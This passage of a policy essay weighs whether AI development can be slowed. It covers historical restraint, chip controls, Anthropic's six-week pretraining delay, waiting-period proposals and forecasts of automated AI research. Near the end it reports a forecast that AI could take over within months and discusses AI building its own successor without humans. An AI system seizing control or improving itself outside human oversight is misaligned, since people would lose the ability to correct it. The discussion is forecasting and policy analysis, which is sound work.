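Grace gives many examples of restraint in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), including nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. In the 1970s, biologists agreed to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA until they had safety rules. US regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A for about three decades, although the bacterium kills around half a million people a year. Grace considers the genetic modification of humans an especially informative example. It could make a country more competitive, but hardly anyone pursues it, and countries reached that point without a treaty. A court in China imprisoned a scientist who had edited the genes of babies.

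AI differs from most of these technologies in ways that make restraint harder. Cloning a person would earn little money, whereas every improvement in AI can bring in revenue long before anyone reaches superintelligence. Many people also find human cloning repugnant, while more than a billion use AI. Nuclear power is a closer comparison because it is also very valuable. Several countries abandoned it or stopped building new plants, but others kept building them.

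Efforts to limit weapons have had mixed results. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could build them, but none of the major nuclear powers has given them up. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which provided for no inspections, and then secretly ran an enormous programme to develop and produce them. A frontier AI programme would be harder to hide, because it needs buildings full of chips and as much electricity as a city. That could change if better algorithms made dangerous AI possible with far fewer chips.

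These cases show that people can hold back a technology for decades, even when it is useful. They are weaker evidence that people would hold back one that investors expect to bring in trillions of dollars.

### Money, chips and permission

Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because technologies develop in whatever direction is profitable and regulation can change what is profitable. At present, financial incentives favour speed. Anthropic has told investors that its products could address a market worth $30 trillion. Clark (2026) reports in *Automating AI Research* that the startup Recursive Superintelligence raised $500 million to automate AI research.

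But money alone can't produce a frontier model. TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A few governments could therefore restrict the supply. Data centres also need electricity, land and local permission. Developers cancelled at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in early 2026, but they can often build elsewhere. Experts surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* expected the largest data centres to reach a total capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 gigawatts in 2024.

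The United States already restricts access to chips to slow Chinese companies. Since 19 November 2026 it has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, including data centres abroad. According to unnamed sources cited by *The Business Times*, the Chinese company Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to these chips entirely. One government's decision could therefore greatly affect how fast a leading company develops AI.

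Slowing a rival does not necessarily slow AI, though. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a bigger lead lets the leader be more careful, so the chip rule could reduce the danger if American companies used the extra time for safety. If they used it to get further ahead, the rule might mainly convince China that it needs its own chips. And if the rule makes the two countries more hostile, e rises, which brings safety back down.

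### What a six-week delay achieves

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the chance of disaster from AI depends on how people build and govern it, rather than being fixed. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to slow down. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still described stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that people would lose the benefits of AI if development stopped or paused.

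But Anthropic had by then delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Its staff and AI agents can keep improving algorithms and existing models, and the new model will benefit from whatever they find. The company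 mainly loses the help that the new model would have given to its research. If that model would have made research 6% faster (an invented figure), going without it for 42 days would set research back by about two and a half days.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, since a delay can use up much of a company's lead without changing the date of dangerous AI by much. It also gives the people working on security six more weeks, but that is much shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk.

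Amodei has also proposed a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Such a rule would slow progress more than a single delayed training run because it applies to each new model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect using the AI Futures Project's model, so its figures in the table are not an independent check on Lifland's.

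| Median delay until | 14-day wait | 60- to 90-day wait | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can fully automate AI research | About 2 weeks | About 2 months | Lifland |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) | Gould and Bostock |

The delays are still modest because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These estimates also depend on the rule applying throughout the acceleration. For the longer wait, Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. To gain years, governments would have to limit the research itself, for example by capping the compute that companies may use for it. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate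 a slowdown with China. If those negotiations failed, he would want the work to resume as slowly as possible without the United States losing to China.

Lifland's proposal also has drawbacks. A pause would delay medical advances, and if chip production continued, companies might progress faster afterwards with the chips they had accumulated. Chan and colleagues warn that a government might abuse badly designed controls to slow every company except its favourite. Karpf objects to letting the companies set the pace themselves, and notes that Amodei wants to slow a race that his own company is winning.

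OpenAI paused its own model training after the attack on Hugging Face in July, according to Axios. Two leading companies therefore slowed some of their work in 2026 without any law requiring it, which is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the prisoner's dilemma. But both slowdowns were limited, and a company might accept a short delay yet refuse one that would make it lose the lead. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing".

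### Talks between governments

According to a summary by Fudan University, Anthropic has argued that one laboratory pausing alone would achieve much less than several pausing together. It has therefore suggested a conditional pause that leading laboratories in several countries would begin jointly and verify.

Governments have only started to cooperate on controlling AI. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. Britain plans to use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, covering oversight, the disclosure of risks and independent checks. None of these steps yet limits how fast anyone may develop AI. An incident channel could still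 make a later agreement easier, because countries would already have some practice exchanging sensitive information.

Domestic regulation could come before an international deal. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that this order may be good, although the group's own long-term plan puts international coordination first. A domestic law would stop American companies from undercutting one another and give inspectors practice. But unless China slowed down too, the law could not gain more time than the American lead over Chinese models, which Amodei puts at rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

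### What forecasters and researchers expect

Forecasts of a fast acceleration usually assume that nobody deliberately slows it. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all predicted that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, suggested a median of early 2028 for superintelligence under a similar assumption. Because both forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown, they can't show that one won't happen. Jurkovic wrote his forecast to persuade people to intervene.

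The AI Futures Project's dates have also moved a lot. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that changes to the group's model during 2025 made its median date for full automation of coding three to five years later. By April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for roughly the same milestone had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). Most of the 2025 change came from better modelling rather than new evidence about AI, so the current dates also depend heavily on the model.

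In a pilot survey, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a more precisely defined acceleration, in which effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period ending before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. The median probability was 20% among eight experts in AI forecasting and 8% among ten "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records on general questions.

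The superforecasters' median rose to 18% when they assumed that AI would outperform human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The experts' median hardly changed, at 20.5%. The groups disagreed much more about the consequences. The survey covered four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID and a halving or doubling of the world's energy use in one year. The experts gave each a median probability above 18%, while the superforecasters gave each less than 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration did not close the gap.

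These medians come from just 18 participants, so they are a rough guide to opinion. They also predate METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled, which might have raised them. But a doubling at one company is well short of two years at triple the old rate.

In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% or greater chance that AI would be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports that he put the chance at 30% by 2027. Clark thinks AI can't yet produce radically new ideas but may not need to, because most AI research consists of scaling systems up, finding out what breaks and fixing it. His forecast is for automation, which might not cause an intelligence explosion. If automation had a 60% chance of happening and a 50% chance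 of then causing an explosion, the chance of an explosion by that route would be 30%.

Paul Christiano, who argued for a slow takeoff in 2018, has become much more alarmed. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months on the current course, and that he wants companies to pause until security and alignment are much better. Mowshowitz adds that many sceptics remain.

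Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Twenty considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But in 16 of the interviews, researchers raised technical reasons to doubt explosive growth, such as limited compute. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their work, while academics more often expected major obstacles.

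The sample probably leans towards people who take the subject seriously, because the interviewers found some of the 182 researchers they invited by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement. The split between companies and universities is also hard to interpret. Company researchers see unreleased models and have watched earlier objections fail, but believers are more likely to join those companies, and the companies want to impress investors. Academics told the interviewers that their culture rewards scepticism, and that talking about an intelligence explosion could make them look like cranks.

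They disagreed about "red lines", thresholds that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments, but almost all supported more transparency. Seventeen expected companies or governments to keep the most capable AI for coding and research to themselves, in which case outsiders might not know that a threshold had been crossed.

In 2025, one professor from China said that people there generally don't believe in an intelligence explosion, and that Chinese AI companies care mainly about applications that make money. This is one person's impression. But American companies often justify their speed by saying that China would otherwise win the AI race, and they have less to fear from slowing down if Chinese companies are not trying to automate AI research as fast as possible. However, a visible American attempt at an intelligence explosion could persuade China to attempt one too.
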